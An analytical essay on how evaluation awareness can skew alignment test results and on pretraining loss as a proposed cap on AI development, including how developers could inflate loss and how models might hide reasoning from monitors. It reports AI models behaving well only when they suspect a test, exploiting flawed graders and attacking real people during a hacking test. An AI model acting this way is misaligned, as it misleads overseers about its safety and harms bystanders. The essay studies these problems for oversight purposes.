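Alignment tests measure how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions. Even without a leaked answer or a faulty grader, a model can get a good score on these tests by behaving well only when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A highly aware model can still give valid results if it is also invariant.

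Today's models very often consider that they might be in an alignment evaluation. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases in a UK government test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This figure shows that the model considered whether it was being tested, but not that it believed it was. A model that had the same thought in 96% of its real conversations would not be able to tell tests from real use. The figure also doesn't show that the thought changed what the model did.

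Counting what models write can also underestimate their awareness of being tested, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 likewise reports significant awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

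A model doesn't always need to recognise a test to cheat on it. On BrowseComp, the model had to know which benchmark it was facing before it could find the key, but a model can edit a test file in front of it without wondering whether anyone is evaluating it. Recognising a test also doesn't always lead to cheating. On a test of ability, the model may simply do its best, like a student in an exam. Awareness is a greater threat to alignment tests because people use them to predict what a model will do when it doesn't suspect a test.

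To find out whether a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness was reduced and less common when it was added. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a simpler experiment on two newer models using a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut built in. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

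peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have acted as a warning to behave well rather than as information about a test. But another of peralice's observations fits the awareness explanation. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On an ordinary coding task whose grader had real flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them anyway. That is a single task, but it suggests that a low rate on honeypots may partly reflect skill at spotting honeypots.

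Even a moderate effect can make test results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 10% of real ones, the misbehaviour rates are

in tests: 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%

in real use: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.5%

An older model that misbehaves in 15% of cases, whether or not it is being tested, would look worse in the tests but be safer in use. The tests would separate the two models clearly, but mostly by their ability to recognise a test.

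During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether improved training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the difference. Settling the question would require an estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour. cheema argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no such estimate, although Anthropic measured how often awareness occurred.

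Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were only simulated. This reasoning doesn't show that the attacks would happen only in tests, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes that it is in a test could make the same mistake in real use.

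## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on AI development

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, and suggested basing limits on AI development partly on it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Because the test consists only of predicting text, a model can't look up an answer, confuse a judge or tamper with a grader. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

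### Calculating loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like", notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for the other tokens in the text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

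loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = exp(loss)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call this loss "average cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

Suppose a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might assign the same tokens 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5.

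Loss also measures compression. A program that uses a model to store text needs about −log₂ p bits for each token, so the first model would average 2 bits per token and the second 1.33. This is the basis of Pachocki's case. Pachocki argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

Loss has good discriminating power in one respect, because every token gets a graded score rather than a pass or fail. Two models that both answer an easy question correctly can still differ in the probability they assign to the answer. Heineman and colleagues used the same property to separate small models on Minerva MATH.

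### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

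Using private code makes contamination unlikely, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. The set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and contains only one kind of text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that developers now train on more code, which would lower loss on code faster than on other text. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact.

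thezvi points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

The acceleration in 2026 is also hard to translate into capability. METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Loss has a natural unit, bits per token, but a fall of 0.1 may improve capability more at some points on the scale than at others.

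### The proposed limits

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss would be only one of the measures, although it is the one he develops.

In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September, Pachocki describes reading models' written reasoning as OpenAI's main way of monitoring their behavior. Pachocki writes that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on this, partly because models with better pretraining had become much smarter even without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki concludes that developers should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows.

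Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names.

**Comparison across laboratories.** Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens in different ways.

Pretraining loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.75 whether a model can break into a computer network. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

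Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without affecting the loss of the base model that pretraining produced.

**An unknown floor.** Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model has 0.732. That difference would be almost half of Astra's avoidable loss if the floor were 0.70, but only 8% if it were 0.40.

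### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Kaplan's main evidence combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but differ by up to 22 points on the index. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. The evaluator measures the loss before that stage, so it can't reflect the change, even with better test data.

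GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Anthropic's index also has weaknesses. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal data to the public data, so the index isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This could distort comparisons between the two companies' models, but it hardly affects the one between GPT-4o and o3. The order of GPT-4.5 and o3 is somewhat less certain because it depends on how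 many of the benchmarks reward the step-by-step reasoning that o3's training developed.

Loss does much better on the newest Claude models:

| Claude model, 2026 | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
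| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These seven models form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher index score. The exception is the August internal model, which scored below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Loss can therefore separate closely related models when their training after pretraining is similar or improves along with pretraining. But loss and index scores both improved over these months, so some agreement would appear even if neither depended much on the other. Loss is least reliable when developers find a new way to improve models after pretraining, which is also when a limit would matter most.

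### Capability, or capability that monitors can't see

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss indicates a minimum level of capability but no maximum. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't reliably rule this out. A limit needs a maximum, because it is meant to ensure that permitted models are not too capable.

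This is a strong objection if the construct is overall capability. But Pachocki's limits depend on progress in monitoring, so the relevant construct may be the ability to do difficult tasks without visible reasoning. Much of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from written reasoning that a monitor could read. If the two models were about equally capable without it, an equal loss would be the right result.

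Some evidence supports this narrower interpretation. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as loss fell. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But Kaplan argues that developers can also build their monitors from better pretrained models, so the monitors may keep up.

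Validating loss for this purpose would take a different study from the one in Kaplan's tables. Researchers would have to test many models with written reasoning turned off and check that loss predicts those results better than it predicts ordinary scores. Even a validated limit on hidden reasoning would not be a limit on danger, because a model whose plans are readable can still do harm if nobody reads them in time or the monitor makes a mistake.

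Pretraining loss is an average over tokens of very different difficulty, so two models with the same loss can differ on the hard tokens. In code, for example, many tokens are brackets and repeated names. Suppose 90% of the tokens are routine and 10% are hard. A model with losses of 0.30 on routine tokens and 6.0 on hard ones has an average of 0.87, and so does a model with losses of 0.40 and 5.1. The second model is better on the hard tokens, which may be more relevant to a limit.

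In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three sets correlated strongly, which weakens the objection that OpenAI tested only code. However, the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between small and large models.

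### Making a model look worse

A limit on pretraining loss would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, the opposite of the incentive on an ordinary leaderboard. Its gameability therefore depends on how far developers can raise the loss without making the finished model less capable. Leaked test data would not be the main concern, because it lowers the loss.

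Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law here. As 凤凰网 summarises the argument, a developer could change how training ends, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data differ from what the model is used to. Each of these could raise the measured loss with little effect on performance after reinforcement learning. They need not be deliberate cheating, since a developer under a cap would have no reason to avoid them. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a high one does the developer almost no harm.

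Such effects can be large. If a developer altered a model to always put 10% of its probability on a token that never appears in the test, every real token would get 90% of its previous probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, whatever the text. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's, though anyone could restore the original model by ignoring the extra token.

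Larsen and colleagues give an even more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens that appear in real text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice either trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities with a short round of extra training.

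It is harder to decide whether some other changes count as gaming. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could worsen its loss on ordinary next-token prediction. Enforcing a rule against deliberate manipulation would then require judging the developer's motives.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless consider a loss limit less gameable than a promise to write a viable safety case, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. A safety case can be vague where the evidence is weak. With a loss limit, the parties can at least agree in advance on the text and formula used to calculate the loss, and an auditor can repeat the calculation.

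### Why the two companies' curves don't line up

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a lower loss (0.237) than GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), but this doesn't show that it predicts text better. Faisal reports Kaplan as saying that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves.

A model's loss per token depends partly on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each assign a 1,000-character passage a total negative log probability of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both a loss of 0.20 per character.

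The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and thezvi notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, an uncorrected curve would understate the improvement.

This difficulty seems the easiest of the four to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, and Ivanov's study already used common texts and corrected for differences in tokenization. But Ivanov could download the models. To test unreleased ones, an outsider would need access to the base model inside the company, and would have to keep the texts secret or replace them regularly.

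### Progress under a fixed loss

Ivanov also estimated how much models could still improve if loss stopped falling. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to two quantities, the base model's loss and the release date:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so the share that continued at a fixed loss was

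6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held under a cap, a 10-point gain that now takes about 9 months would take about 17. Both rates use the same index, so at any given level of capability their ratio doesn't depend on how the index spaces its units.

Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models or to a world with a cap. A cap would give developers a reason to shift staff and computing power to later training, so progress at a fixed loss could exceed the 52% estimate. It could also be slower if later training depends on steadily better base models. Open-weight developers can also improve their models by training on answers from stronger closed models, which frontier developers cannot do. The estimate also assumes that nobody manipulates the loss. It is best read as a rough sign that a cap would slow progress considerably but not stop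 it.

### Whether a cap would make training less safe

The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers might respond to a cap by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the cap would not count it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and rewards. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of what its developers want, as happened with the judge that marked empty answers as correct.

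Kaplan published automated audit scores for four Claude models as evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. The models went through later training at the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness. That awareness may have improved its behaviour in the audits, as peralice's honeypot experiment suggests. The table also provides little evidence about what would happen if developers applied much more reinforcement learning to the smaller models, since nobody varied the amount.

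The comparison is also uncertain once monitoring is taken into account. Heavier reinforcement learning could produce more misbehaviour than stronger pretraining, but that misbehaviour could be easier for monitors to detect. Kaplan judges that capping pretraining alone carries the greater risk, but the published figures are not enough to confirm or refute this.

### The AI Futures Project's assessment

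Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development.

Besides gaming, Larsen and colleagues worry most about overhang, meaning progress that developers accumulate but don't use. Researchers could keep finding better training methods under the cap. If a company then broke the agreement, or the parties relaxed it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the cap. Others could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well as the training runs. They note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a temporary delay can still be worthwhile.

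They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough that later training alone could turn them into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. In their view, this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, because developers could add other limits once the first one existed. They support the proposal only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

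Another argument for loss is that the usual alternatives, benchmarks and training compute, have become less useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss continued to track progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify frontier models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does.

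### Several measures and outside evaluators

The two chief scientists, Pachocki and Kaplan, disagree less than Faisal's article implies when it describes Kaplan as saying that the brake "would not work". Pachocki's proposed limits already include measurements other than loss, and 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain.

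An index of finished models would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, whereas pretraining loss did not. Kaplan also argues that developers would find it harder to make such an index look worse, because they would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results. But Kaplan overlooks the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro. A developer under a cap could report scores from a basic harness while its staff used a better one. The benchmarks in an index also saturate, so somebody would have to keep adding harder ones.

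If developers averaged the measures, a model's high loss could offset a dangerous ability to evade monitors. A limit that applied as soon as any one measure crossed its threshold would prevent this and remove much of the incentive to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. However, it would cause more false alarms, because each additional measure could wrongly trigger the limit.

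Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work within the companies and check the measures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed giving such evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. With that access, evaluators could run a model with the best available harness, examine its training and look for the manipulations that worry Larsen and colleagues.

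METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how much of the evaluators' work the public might not see. The evaluators could publish their overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts the evaluators can't check which one they chose or why. A shared limit would face the same conflict, since the details that rival companies need to verify one another's figures may also help them catch up.
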